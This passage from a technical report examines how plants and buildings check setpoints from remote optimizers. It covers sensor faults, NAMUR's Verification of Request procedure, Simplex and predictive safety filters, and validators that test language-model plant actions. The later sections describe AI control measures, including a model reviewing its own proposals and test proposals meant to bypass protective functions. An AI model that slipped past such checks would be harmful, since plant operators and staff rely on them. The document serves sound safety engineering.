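In these plants, water from all the chillers flowed into a common pipe. A main supply sensor in the pipe showed whether the water met its temperature limit, while each chiller's controller used the chiller's own sensor to hold its setpoint. When only one chiller was running, its sensor and the main supply sensor should have read nearly the same.

In one case, the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, whose reading had an upper limit of 45 °F. When the setpoint was 45 °F, the controller cooled the water until the chiller's sensor read 45 °F and the main sensor read 43 °F. The optimizer had learned this difference from the data, so it sent a setpoint of 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to its 45 °F limit.

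A local check that applied the same limit by capping the chiller's setpoint at 45 °F would have blocked a good setpoint in this case. It would have lowered the setpoint from 47 °F to 45 °F, and the chiller would have made 43 °F water, using more electricity than necessary for as long as the sensors disagreed.

This conclusion depends on Luo and colleagues' assumption that the main sensor is right. The table shows the effect of a 47 °F setpoint when the sensor is right and in two other cases.

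| Sensor condition | Main sensor reads | True water temperature | Effect of a 45 °F cap on the setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | 45 °F | 45 °F | Blocks a good setpoint |
| Main sensor reads 2 °F low | 45 °F | 47 °F | Blocks a bad setpoint |
| Both sensors are correct | 47 °F | 47 °F | Blocks a bad setpoint |

If the main sensor is the faulty one, the water is 2 °F too warm. The optimizer's filter would not detect this, because it was trained to predict the main sensor's readings. Automatic ejection wouldn't help either if it relied on the same sensor. Only the fixed cap would block the setpoint, though without detecting the fault.

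The readings are identical in the first two rows, so no check that uses only these two sensors can show which one is wrong. An engineer can run each chiller alone and compare its sensor with the main sensor. If all three chiller sensors read 2 °F above the main sensor, the main sensor is probably wrong, but if only one does, that chiller's sensor is more likely to be wrong. A technician could also settle the question with an accurate thermometer.

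The last row shows what can happen after a repair. The plant's data contained a sudden jump when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. If the optimizer kept sending 47 °F after such a repair, the water really would reach 47 °F. The main sensor would show the violation, and the plant could respond. The optimizer retrained every day, but on all the data so far, so it might take a while to unlearn the old difference.

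A compromise is to let the local cap follow the difference between the sensors by no more than, say, 1 °F until someone has checked them. The cap would then be 46 °F. If the chiller's sensor is wrong, the water is 1 °F colder than necessary, and if the main sensor is wrong, it is 1 °F too warm. Either error is half the worst case without the compromise.

### Later trials in occupied buildings

Long trials of such controllers remain rare. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on tests in real buildings. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) draws on that review and counts only 17 studies, out of 2,892, that lasted more than 30 days in a large, occupied commercial building.

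Zanetti and colleagues ran an unusually long trial, in which their controller operated two floors of a Berkeley office building for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. The controller used a model of the building to plan 24 hours ahead. It cut energy use by about 40% in the first tests and 45% in later ones.

During a wildfire, the operators closed the building's outside-air dampers. The controller malfunctioned because it still operated as if outside air were available. One of its constraints made this worse by requiring a minimum flow of outside air, which is normally sensible but was the opposite of what the operators wanted. The researchers added a wildfire mode that set both the minimum and maximum flow to zero. A local consistency check that compared the requested airflow with the position of the dampers could have detected the conflict earlier and switched to the fallback.

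Equipment failures caused a similar problem. In March 2025, one rooftop cooling unit had no working compressors and another had only half its capacity, but the controller's limits were still set for two fully working units. The researchers changed the units' maximum cooling power to 0% and 50%. The controller then drew in cold air all night before a warm day, which reduced the midday heat but made some rooms too cold. This response depended on people noticing the failures and editing the limits by hand, although Pritoni and colleagues describe it as autonomous. They also found that lost connections and server restarts could leave a controller without the data it needed, so their trials required watchdogs and constant human monitoring.

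A correct limit can still allow a setpoint that makes people uncomfortable. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. A fixed rule blocked any heating setpoint below 17 °C. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the reinforcement-learning controller. Two of those times, the setpoint and the room were both at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred at that time. A minimum of 19 °C might have prevented those complaints, but it would also have blocked the 18 °C they wanted at night.

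That controller saved an estimated 20.9% of heating energy, partly by keeping the house at an average of 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under ordinary control. After the researchers accounted for indoor temperature, the saving was 8.0%. A comparison based on energy alone would therefore have included savings that came from making the house less comfortable.

The house had a sensor mismatch too. The controllers measured the air returning to the heating system, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere and often stopped the heating early. Communication faults could also prevent a setpoint from taking effect, so the software would learn from an action that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the result for training, much as an optimizer can read RCAS_OUT on a fieldbus controller.

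Prediction errors caused smaller violations in another home. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller trained in simulation kept most rooms within their comfort limits, but a bathroom and dressing area briefly exceeded its upper limit by less than 1 °C. The simulation did not reproduce the heat from sunlight well, and a margin for uncertainty is meant to absorb this sort of error.

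Engineers can test a controller's checks before letting it control anything. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run in shadow mode on 104 hotel cooling units since September 2026, recording its advice without acting on it. The system recommends valve positions directly instead of temperature setpoints. A fixed rule limits each change to 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the valve's last commanded position, whoever gave the command. Opening a valve from 20% to 100% would take 40 minutes, even if the room had become hot.

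The system automatically gives up control if its measured violation rate reaches 60%. In a simulation of one unit, the comfort violation rate was 57.4% under the historical control and 42.3% under the new controller. A stricter threshold of 20% would therefore have removed the new controller despite the improvement. Comparing the two violation rates under similar conditions would be a fairer test than any fixed threshold.

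Ali and colleagues also found a fault in how the system reported its status. In tests, 78 of the 104 units reported that AI control was active while the software was withholding every command. An operator relying on that status would have wrongly believed that the AI was controlling the valves.

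## The NAMUR procedure for verifying outside requests

The data-center and building controllers each had checks designed for one system. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, has drawn up a general procedure, Verification of Request (VoR), for plants that let outside software ask for changes. NAMUR describes it in recommendation NE 178, which its *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates to March 10, 2025.

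NE 178 is part of the NAMUR Open Architecture. *MTP and NOA* (2021), a joint report by the industry bodies NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, explains that this architecture leaves the existing control system unchanged and adds a second channel, which carries plant data out to monitoring and optimization software. The channel is one-way, so an intruder can't use it to reach the equipment. A remote optimizer can't use it to send setpoints either, so someone at the plant would have to enter them by hand. VoR provides a separate, guarded way back. According to a summary from the trade fair Valve World Expo, the aim of NE 178 is to return recommendations to the control system in a highly automated way without endangering the plant's safety or availability.

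### From request to equipment

The procedure has three components. The request issuer is the outside application, such as a remote optimizer. The verification of request (VoR) server receives its requests, and a virtual automation server (VAS) connects the VoR server to the control system. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) models the procedure with these components. NE 178 was still a draft, so Pakala and Diedrich worked from a 2022 article by Iatrou, Hoppe and Erni. The table follows their account.

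| Step | Component | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorization | VoR server | Confirms who sent the request and what that sender may ask for |
| Verification | VoR server | Tests the request against true-or-false rules written by the plant owner |
| Mapping | VoR server or VAS | Translates the request into changes to particular plant variables |
| Acceptance | VAS | Checks whether the plant is ready for the change |
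| Mapping verification | VAS | Checks whether each translated change is needed and possible |
| Execution | VAS | Sends the changes to the control system |
| Feedback | VAS, then VoR server | Reports the result to the request issuer |

In *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) worked from the published NE 178 and included another step, propagation, in which the request waits in a priority queue between mapping and acceptance. They found that NE 178 gives no specific guidance for carrying out each step, so they wrote their own rules and ran them on an industrial PC connected to a laboratory plant.

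One example request was to set a stirring motor to 700 rpm. The sender, an administrator, was allowed to change motor speeds. Another user, Alice, could adjust flow rates on the same unit but not motor speeds, so the system refused the same kind of request from her. The verification rules required a description, a positive priority number, at least one parameter and a new value. These rules check only whether the request is complete, so a request for 7,000 rpm would also pass. Mapping then matched the request to the motor's speed setpoint and its limit of 2,000 rpm. Acceptance required key staff to be present and the equipment to be available, idle and free of warnings. Finally, mapping verification compared 700 rpm with the limit, and the system wrote the new setpoint.

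Requiring equipment to be idle makes sense when someone is reconfiguring a plant between batches. But it would block every setpoint from an optimizer that adjusts a running heater, so the owner of a plant that uses one would need a different acceptance rule.

A request can also specify a relative change, such as an increase of 30%. Mapping verification calculates the new value from the current one and tests the result. If a faulty optimizer repeatedly requests a 30% increase for a motor set to 700 rpm, the first four requests raise the setpoint to 910, 1,183, 1,538 and 1,999 rpm, and only the fifth exceeds the limit. A cap on total change, like the one in Joo and Kim's checking code, would catch this fault earlier.

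Zhao and colleagues store the queue on disk so that a power cut doesn't erase any requests, but an old request can then take effect when the power returns. Their sample rules check the plant's state at that moment but not the request's age. Each request includes its creation time, so the owner could easily add a maximum age.

VoR handles requests one at a time. NAMUR has a separate recommendation, NE 194, for software that supplies setpoints continuously. It covers limits, rates of change, frozen values, a watchdog and a fallback.

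### Why the requester never addresses equipment

An outside application requests a result, such as shutting off the water to a tank, and the plant determines which valve to close. The requester usually doesn't know how the plant works internally, and the owner may want to keep that information private. According to Valve World Expo's summary, one purpose of NE 178 is to protect know-how about a plant's architecture and automation.

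The translation also limits what an intruder can do. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a request fails if it doesn't match a type of change that the owner has defined. Someone with a stolen password can therefore request only the defined changes that the password's holder is allowed to request. If the password gave direct write access, the intruder might be able to open any valve in the plant.

However, the translation can be wrong. If an engineer links "close the water supply" to the wrong valve, the request can pass every later step, because the wrong valve may also be available and permitted to close. Trying out each type of request before the plant starts up would reveal such an error.

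The translation also requires information about the plant's layout. In Pakala and Diedrich's model, the VoR server holds all of it. Zhao and colleagues object that an intruder who broke into that server could learn the layout. They put all the steps on one on-site computer, which simplifies maintenance but lets an intruder who controls that computer bypass them all. They also criticize a 2023 design by Grüner and Trosten that places VoR functions in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where they are more exposed to attack and no longer work as local checks.

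### Refusing the whole request

If a request contains several changes and one fails a test, the plant makes none of them. Zhao and colleagues show why in their sample rules, where two pumps feed materials A and B in a ratio of 1 to 3 and their power must stay below 20 kW and 30 kW respectively.

Suppose pump A is running at 12 kW and pump B at 22 kW, flow is proportional to power, and an optimizer requests 50% more of both materials. Pump A would need 18 kW, which is permitted, but pump B would need 33 kW, which is not.

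| Response | Pump A | Pump B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only the permitted change | 18 kW | 22 kW | 1 to 2 |
| Clamp pump B just below its limit | 18 kW | About 30 kW | 1 to 2.7 |
| Refuse the whole request | 12 kW | 22 kW | 1 to 3 |

Only refusal preserves the recipe, but it gives up some production, because a 30% increase would have been within both limits, at 15.6 kW and 28.6 kW. The plant gets that increase only if the optimizer makes a second, smaller request.

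Testing all the changes first doesn't guarantee that they all take effect. If the connection to the control system fails after pump A has sped up, the ratio is wrong even though the request passed every test. The plant also needs a way to write the values together, or to restore the old ones if a write fails.

### What the feedback hides

The VAS sends its feedback only to the VoR server, which checks each message before passing it on. The request issuer learns the status of its request but receives no internal information about the plant. According to Pakala and Diedrich, a sender who fails authentication gets no reply. The system stores every request and message with a timestamp so the owner can later trace what happened.

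Brief feedback makes it harder for an intruder to learn how the plant works, but also for a legitimate optimizer to correct a request. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the only feedback on an out-of-range value was that the request had failed mapping verification. In the pump example, that feedback wouldn't include which pump was the problem or how much the optimizer should reduce its request. The optimizer might try 40%, which would also fail, before trying 30%.

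In the same tests, the message for the successful request included the name of the control variable, and one refusal stated that key personnel were not present. This information would be useful to an operator, but also to an intruder who wanted to know when the plant was unattended. The VoR server should remove these details from any message that leaves the site.

### Closing the inlet of a water tank

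Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the procedure with a single water tank. A pump supplies the tank through an inlet valve, and water leaves through an outlet valve. The tank's controller closes the inlet and opens the outlet when the level is one unit below its maximum, and does the reverse when the level is one unit above its minimum.

In the demonstration, an outside application asks to shut off the water supply because of an unforeseen event. It can only ask to close or open the inlet valve. The VoR server confirms that the application may make the request and identifies the valve. The VAS finds the variable that operates the valve and accepts the request, since this change doesn't require staff on site. It then reads the water level. If the level is below the midpoint of its limits, the VAS refuses the request so that the tank isn't left with too little water. Otherwise it closes both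 valves, presumably to keep the remaining water in the tank, and reports that it has carried out the request.

The level test checks whether a request is consistent with the current level. Suppose the limits are 20 and 100 liters, so the midpoint is 60. A request to close the inlet passes at 75 liters and fails at 45.

The check can accept a bad request or refuse a good one. If the level sensor reads 75 liters when the tank holds 45, a bad request passes. If the request is made because the supply is contaminated, closing the inlet is right at any level, but the VAS would refuse at 45 liters. Contaminated water could then keep entering the tank until someone on site closed the valve. The owner could prevent this by adding a separate request type for contamination, with no minimum level.

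The tank's controller might also undo a request that passed. If the request arrives when the level is 99 liters, the VAS closes both valves, but the controller opens the outlet at that level. Unless something suspends the controller, the tank drains to 21 liters, and the controller then reopens the inlet. An acceptance rule could avoid this by requiring the controller to be in manual mode first.

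The final message can be wrong too. Pakala and Diedrich assume that the valves follow their commands without error, so the VAS would report success even if the inlet valve had jammed open. A position sensor on the valve would detect the jam.

The demonstration shows that engineers can implement the procedure, with its separate components and its refusals, using existing industrial software standards. It doesn't measure how many bad requests the procedure catches, because Pakala and Diedrich didn't test the procedure on a varied set of bad requests and count the refusals. The journal version, *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025), uses the same tank.

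### Automatic acceptance and the presence of staff

According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for plants to automate acceptance and keep people out of it. Yet in their example, a request should fail this step because it arrives when the staff needed to monitor the change are absent.

A plant can satisfy both requirements by checking automatically whether staff are present. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the control system supplies a true-or-false value for whether key personnel are present, and the request fails if it is false.

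Checking that someone is present gives less protection than operator confirmation. A technician repairing a pump counts as present but may know nothing about the request. That technician can help if the change goes wrong and an alarm sounds, but can't stop a bad setpoint beforehand. The presence value may also be out of date. If an operator sets it by hand at the start of a shift and forgets to clear it, the plant will accept requests all night with nobody there.

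The rule can also block many good requests. If a plant is staffed 12 hours a day and an optimizer spreads its requests evenly around the clock, half of them arrive when the site is empty, and the plant refuses them however good they are. Queuing them until morning doesn't help much, because many would be out of date by then.

A better solution is to require staff on site only for changes that need watching. At the water tank, nobody had to be present to close a valve, but restarting a reactor might require two people. For setpoints, the owner could allow small changes at any hour and require someone on site for larger ones. The sample rules of Zhao and colleagues do not make this distinction, but users can edit them.

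### Laboratory tests and industrial use

Zhao and colleagues tested their system with one valid case and seven invalid ones, and it handled all eight as expected. Operators triggered the requests by hand because the connection to the cloud wasn't finished.

One of the seven invalid cases was an empty queue, so it contained no request to refuse. Each of the other six broke a rule meant to catch it. The tests show that the rules work as written, but not how often a harmful request would satisfy all of them. For instance, the motor rule sets a maximum of 2,000 rpm but no minimum, so a request for 0 rpm could pass and leave a mixture unstirred. Even if the six were a random sample of bad requests, the true miss rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The tests included only one valid request, which is too few to estimate the false rejection rate.

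Industrial experience is also limited. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes three demonstrators from 2017 and 2018 that analyzed data from valves, flowmeters and pH sensors. A VoR guard admitted only encrypted information from registered applications, with values in a specified range. The demonstrators displayed advice on an operator's screen and didn't change setpoints automatically. At the time, Yokogawa knew of no commercial system that included the return path. Zhao and colleagues mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson, but write that industry has not yet fully implemented the NE 178 procedure.

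Weber's *The next consistent step for NOA* reports that NAMUR and the manufacturers' association ZVEI chose PROFIBUS & PROFINET International (PI), an industrial communications organization, to develop the architecture's specifications and certification. In December 2025, PI's *Call for Experts* invited member companies to join a new working group on VoR. Industrial Production Worldwide's *Steering Committee reviews practicality of NOA specifications* describes plans for pilot applications to check that the specifications work in practice.

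As with Google's local check, engineers could estimate the missing error rates in a pilot by reviewing the refusals and sending deliberately bad requests. The bad requests should go to a copy of the system that isn't connected to equipment. People who haven't seen the rules should write these requests. Otherwise, the test would again contain only the errors the rules were designed to catch.

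## Simulating the plant forward before accepting a setpoint

A setpoint can pass every test of the plant's present state and still cause trouble later, because equipment takes time to respond. A tank may be within its limits now and overflow in ten minutes, even if someone starts to close the inlet valve in five. A check can catch such a setpoint by predicting its effects and testing whether the plant could still reach a safe state afterwards. Unlike fixed limits and rate limits, this check requires a model of the plant.

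### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture uses this test to decide whether a high-performance controller or a high-assurance one should run a system. Switching between them combines the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). The computer scientist Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

The high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Engineers build the other controller with conservative methods and check it thoroughly. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the flight envelope of that simpler design. In a plant with a remote optimizer, the on-site fallback would correspond to this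 second controller.

A decision module chooses between the two controllers. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy every limit, and recoverable states as the admissible ones from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable because of inertia. A tank filled to 3.99 m is within a 4 m limit, but if water is pouring in and the valve closes slowly, the level will pass 4 m whatever the controller does. The module therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

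The test can take very little computation. In the Simplex designs that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, the decision module only has to evaluate one inequality, xᵀPx < 1, where x is the state of the system and P is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance. The states that satisfy this inequality are the recoverable ones, and they form an ellipsoid.

Google's and Trane's plants removed the optimizer from control after it had broken a constraint. Simplex switches to the fallback controller while the fallback can still prevent a violation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that Simplex can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable.

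*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A stuck valve or a false level reading could defeat it. Engineers also disagree about how much they must prove about the simple controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some require heavy verification of the simple controller and the switching logic, while others make no assumptions about the simple controller. The stricter view seems wiser for a plant, because its fallback rules may have worked for years without ever starting from the unusual conditions that an optimizer can create.

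### The closest safe input

Simplex replaces the complex controller's command entirely, even if a slightly smaller change would have been safe. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed a predictive safety filter that changes the command as little as possible. They designed it for reinforcement learning, but it works with any source of commands, including a person.

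At each time step, the filter solves this problem:

minimize ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to

x₀ = the plant's current state

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), for each step i from 0 to N − 1

xᵢ within the limits on the plant, and uᵢ within the limits on inputs

x_N in the safe set

Here u_L is the proposed input, and u₀, u₁ and so on are the inputs in the filter's own plan. The model f predicts the next state, x, from the present state and input. The safe set is a group of states from which a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. The filter finds the input closest to u_L for which the model predicts a path that stays within every limit and ends in the safe set. The input u can be a setpoint if f includes the on-site controller that follows it.

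The filter sends only u₀ to the equipment and keeps the remaining inputs as a backup plan. If the proposed input already begins an acceptable path, the distance is zero and the input passes unchanged. At the next time step, the filter solves the problem again. If it finds no full-length plan, it uses what remains of the previous one, which leads to the safe set in at most N steps. The known controller then takes over. With a perfect model, the plant therefore always has a safe path to follow.

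Real models have errors, so the full version of the filter tightens the limits, more for later steps than for earlier ones, because errors accumulate. It also keeps the plan in conditions where the model is reliable. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that the plant then stays within all its limits, at all times, with at least a probability that the engineer chooses. The proof needs four main assumptions:

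- A safe set exists, with a controller that works inside it.
- Feedback can bring the plant back toward the planned path after a small deviation.
- The engineer has a valid bound on the model's error, and the plan stays where that error is small enough for the tightened limits.
- The filter can find a plan when it first starts.

The bound on model error is probably the hardest of these to justify in a plant. Pumps wear and heat exchangers get dirty, so a bound based on last year's data may no longer hold.

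Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The learning software had to swing it upright, to 180°, without passing 185°. It succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same software broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The margins were large, though, tightening the limits by more than a third by the end of each 20-step plan.

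### A tank with a 4 m limit

In an invented example of the calculation, a tank has a floor area of 10 m² and a level limit of 4 m, and water leaves it at 1.2 m³/min. An optimizer sends a new inflow setpoint every 5 minutes. The inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close at a steady rate. Once it is closed, the level can only fall, so the safe set is every state with the valve closed and the level no higher than 4 m.

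With the level at 3.0 m, the optimizer requests an inflow of 2 m³/min. The tank gains 0.8 m³ a minute, so after 5 minutes the level is 3.4 m. If the valve then begins to close, the inflow stays above the outflow for another 2 minutes, which adds 0.08 m. The level peaks at 3.48 m, so the filter accepts the request.

For any inflow q above 1.2 m³/min and starting level h, the peak is

h + (q − 1.2)/2 + (q − 1.2)²/(4q)

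The second term is the rise before the valve starts to close, and the third is the rise while it closes.

| Level now | Level after 5 minutes at 2 m³/min | Peak if the valve then closes | Inflow the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 3.40 m | 3.48 m | 2 m³/min, as requested |
| 3.55 m | 3.95 m | 4.03 m | About 1.95 m³/min |
| 3.6 m | 4.00 m | 4.08 m | About 1.88 m³/min |

The middle row shows why the plan has to end in the safe set. A check that forecast only the next 5 minutes would accept the request, because the level would end at 3.95 m, below the 4 m limit. By then it would be too late to keep the level from exceeding the limit.

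A fixed limit can't match these results. Capping the inflow at 1.88 m³/min would protect the tank at 3.6 m, but it would also block the harmless request at 3.0 m and be too high to protect the tank at 3.8 m. A Simplex design would protect the tank at all three levels, but less precisely. If the largest possible inflow is 2 m³/min, the design switches to its simple controller above 3.52 m. If that controller just closes the inlet, the plant loses all its inflow at 3.6 m, whereas the forward simulation cuts the requested inflow by only 6%.

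The filter only enforces limits. Suppose the optimizer keeps requesting 2 m³/min after the reduction to 1.88. Five minutes later, the level is 3.94 m and the filter allows only 1.2 m³/min. The valve takes about 2 minutes to reduce the flow that far, and the level settles at 4 m. Repeated requests can therefore hold the tank at its limit, so the limit must be set with a margin below the level at which an interlock acts. The filter also passes setpoints that waste energy without approaching any limit.

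The check can also reduce good setpoints. If an operator is about to start a second outlet pump, an inflow of 2 m³/min may be safe at a level of 3.6 m, but the model still uses an outflow of 1.2 m³/min.

### Several setpoints at once

Projection means replacing a proposed action with the nearest permitted one. Clamping a single setpoint is the simplest case. Projection is more useful when a limit applies to several setpoints together.

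*District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a simulated district cooling system, which supplies chilled water to many buildings. A single system can draw up to 100 MW, so the grid operator may pay for it to cut its power at short notice. Yu and colleagues trained software to do this by adjusting the water flow to each building. Because the software learned by trial and error, they added a safe layer that corrected unsafe control signals before they could break the limit on total power. The layer was part of the optimizer, but an on-site controller could do the same calculation.

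Suppose two buildings request 60 and 50 kg of water per second, and the total must not exceed 100. Projection picks the nearest permitted pair, 55 and 45, which cuts both flows equally. That may be wrong if one building is a hospital and the other an office. Engineers can give the hospital's flow more weight in the distance calculation, so that the office loses more. They also have to choose weights when setpoints have different units, to set how a change of 1 °C compares with a change of 1 kg per second.

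Projection can also preserve a recipe by treating the fixed ratio between the two pumps as a constraint. Instead of refusing the requested 50% increase, it can raise both pumps by about 36%, the most that pump B's limit allows.

### Language models that propose plant actions

Since 2025, several research groups have put a simulator or another automatic test between a language model and a plant. In the usual procedure, the model proposes an action and the software tests it. If the action fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failures, a fallback or an operator takes over.

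*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) first tests the loop on a planning problem. The model had to find a route from a fault to normal operation through a network of plant states, and the software checked each step against a complete list of allowed transitions, so it could catch every forbidden step. On the largest networks, with 25 states, GPT-4o's first route was valid 80% of the time, and up to five retries raised this to 100%. The check also kept out a small Llama model's invalid routes but couldn't make that model useful. Its success rate rose only from 25% to 30%, and it often repeated routes that the software had already rejected.

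They then had language models set the power of two small laboratory heaters, one of which had a fan blowing on it. One test predicted whether the action would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and another checked that the power was between 0 and 0.3 W. With GPT-3.5 on the real heaters, the first test led to 39 retries and the second to 20. The average temperature error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 under an ordinary PID controller. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best action it had, so an action could fail the test and still reach the heaters.

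The experiment also showed why a language model should not predict the effects of its own actions. In one case, the correct equations gave a temperature of 306.2 K after 30 seconds, while the language model predicted 309.5 K. Its mistakes included ignoring heat losses and treating a long interval as a single step.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that included a full simulation of the plant. The plant, a chemical reactor, was also simulated. When a fault occurred, a language model proposed new setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. The simulator predicted the result, and fixed rules checked it for broken limits, slow recovery and excessive overshoot. For example, when dirt on the cooling surface let the reactor overheat, a lower inflow setpoint reduced the heat from the reaction, and production continued at a lower rate.

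GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable set of setpoints in 28 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The hardest fault was a cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini solved it in all ten runs, usually after about two retries, but GPT-4o-mini solved it in only four. In the other six, it used up its retries and a fixed fallback policy took over. Vyas and colleagues counted these runs as failures of the language model, but the local check succeeded in them because the unsuitable setpoints never took effect.

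Some validators don't simulate anything. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model that can run on site chose the heating or cooling power for a simulated room. The validator calculated the action that a set of expert rules would choose and rejected anything else. After too many failures, it applied the rules' action. The model's choice matched the rules' in 91.5% of 15,000 steps. This check blocks every departure from the rules, including any that would have been better, so the plant could simply run on the rules.

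### Twenty faults in a simulated chemical plant

The most detailed comparison of such checks is in *OperAItor*, by Vyas and Mercangöz (2026). They simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant had eight control loops and 11 interlocks. A language model could change setpoints within fixed ranges, change the production rate or start spare pumps, but couldn't override an interlock. They ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

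They compared five arrangements:

- No check beyond whether the command was valid and in range.
- Review by a second call to the same language model.
- A 30-minute simulation of each proposal. If no proposal fully restored the plant, the software applied the best one, provided that it did better than no action.
- Rule checks on the evidence, authority and operating procedure behind each action, with no prediction of its effects.
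- The same rule checks followed by a 30-minute simulation, which rejected any action predicted to cross a protective limit or to reduce the safety margin too far.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. GPT-5 nano ran under two procedures. In one, it could make a new decision every 5 minutes while a fault lasted. In the other, it acted only after certain events, such as a new alarm. Llama 3.2 ran under only the second.

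| Check | GPT-5 nano, every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, after events | Llama 3.2, after events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second language-model call | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rule checks | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rule checks and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Simulation helped most when the language model could intervene repeatedly. In that case, simulation raised the estimated savings from $179,000 to $260,000, out of a loss of $399,000 without a language model. Most of this money comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

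In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column began to leak. With no check, the language model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began. Without the language model, the plant would have lasted about 36 minutes. The new setpoint was within its permitted range, so a range check would not have stopped it. With the simulation check, the plant reduced production and raised a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

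However, the rule checks did at least as well as simulation in all three columns without predicting anything. They required the model to fill in a structured record of its evidence and reasons, which Vyas and Mercangöz suggest may have guided the small Llama model toward useful actions. In each of four pump failures, Llama did nothing without a check, but with the rule checks a spare pump started within 2.5 minutes. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

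Adding simulation to the rule checks increased the number of stops in all three columns, possibly because the simulation check rejected any action predicted to cross a protective limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner. Refusing a setpoint usually wastes a little energy in a healthy plant, but a false rejection can lead to a shutdown in a plant that is already failing.

The results include few direct measurements of the checks' errors. In a separate test, the researchers submitted 20 prepared proposals that the rule-based system should have refused, and it blocked 12. The proposals included attempts to bypass a protective function and requests for emergency cooling without evidence. A catch rate of 60% is low for proposals the researchers wrote themselves, though they warn that it is not an estimate for arbitrary proposals. They also report that the simulation check accepted the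 model's first proposal in only 3% of decisions when the model could act every 5 minutes. Many of the rejected proposals might have helped without fully restoring the plant, so the other 97% is not a false rejection rate.

### Model error and shared mistakes

The simulation check in *OperAItor* had an exact copy of the plant, including its true current state. One of the faults was a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low. The ordinary controllers used the false reading, but the simulation started from the true pressure. In a real plant, it would probably start from the sensor reading. With the reactor at 4.0 bar, where the first high-pressure interlock acts, the simulation would start at 2.8 bar and predict pressures well below the interlock limit.

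Even a small error matters near a limit. Suppose the outflow from the example tank is really 1.1 m³/min instead of 1.2. From 3.6 m, the filter allows an inflow of up to 1.88 m³/min, but the level then peaks at 4.07 m. If the filter uses a limit of 3.9 m, it allows only 1.72 m³/min, and the true peak is 3.97 m. This margin prevents the violation, but if the outflow really is 1.2 m³/min, the margin blocks safe setpoints between 1.72 and 1.88 m³/min.

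A disturbance can also leave the filter without any plan. If a surge lifts the level to 4.02 m, no path can satisfy the 4 m limit, because the level has already passed it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the original filter fail. They added a second calculation that always has a solution because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. It steers the system back to where the original filter works, which in the tank would mean closing the inlet.

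Some errors are too large for a margin to cover. Vyas and colleagues note that their simulator can test actions only against faults engineers have modeled. A new kind of leak would be missing from the simulation, much as a reaction was missing from the refinery optimizer's model.

The worst case for a local check is a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the optimizer. If both wrongly assume an outflow of 1.2 m³/min, the optimizer chooses an inflow that is slightly too high and the setpoint passes the simulator's check. This could easily happen if the optimizer's supplier also provides the simulator. The filter in the Trane trials had this weakness because it used the optimizer's own neural networks to make predictions. The second language-model call in *OperAItor* had it too, because the same model wrote and reviewed each proposal. Adding that review increased the number of stops in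 two of the three columns.

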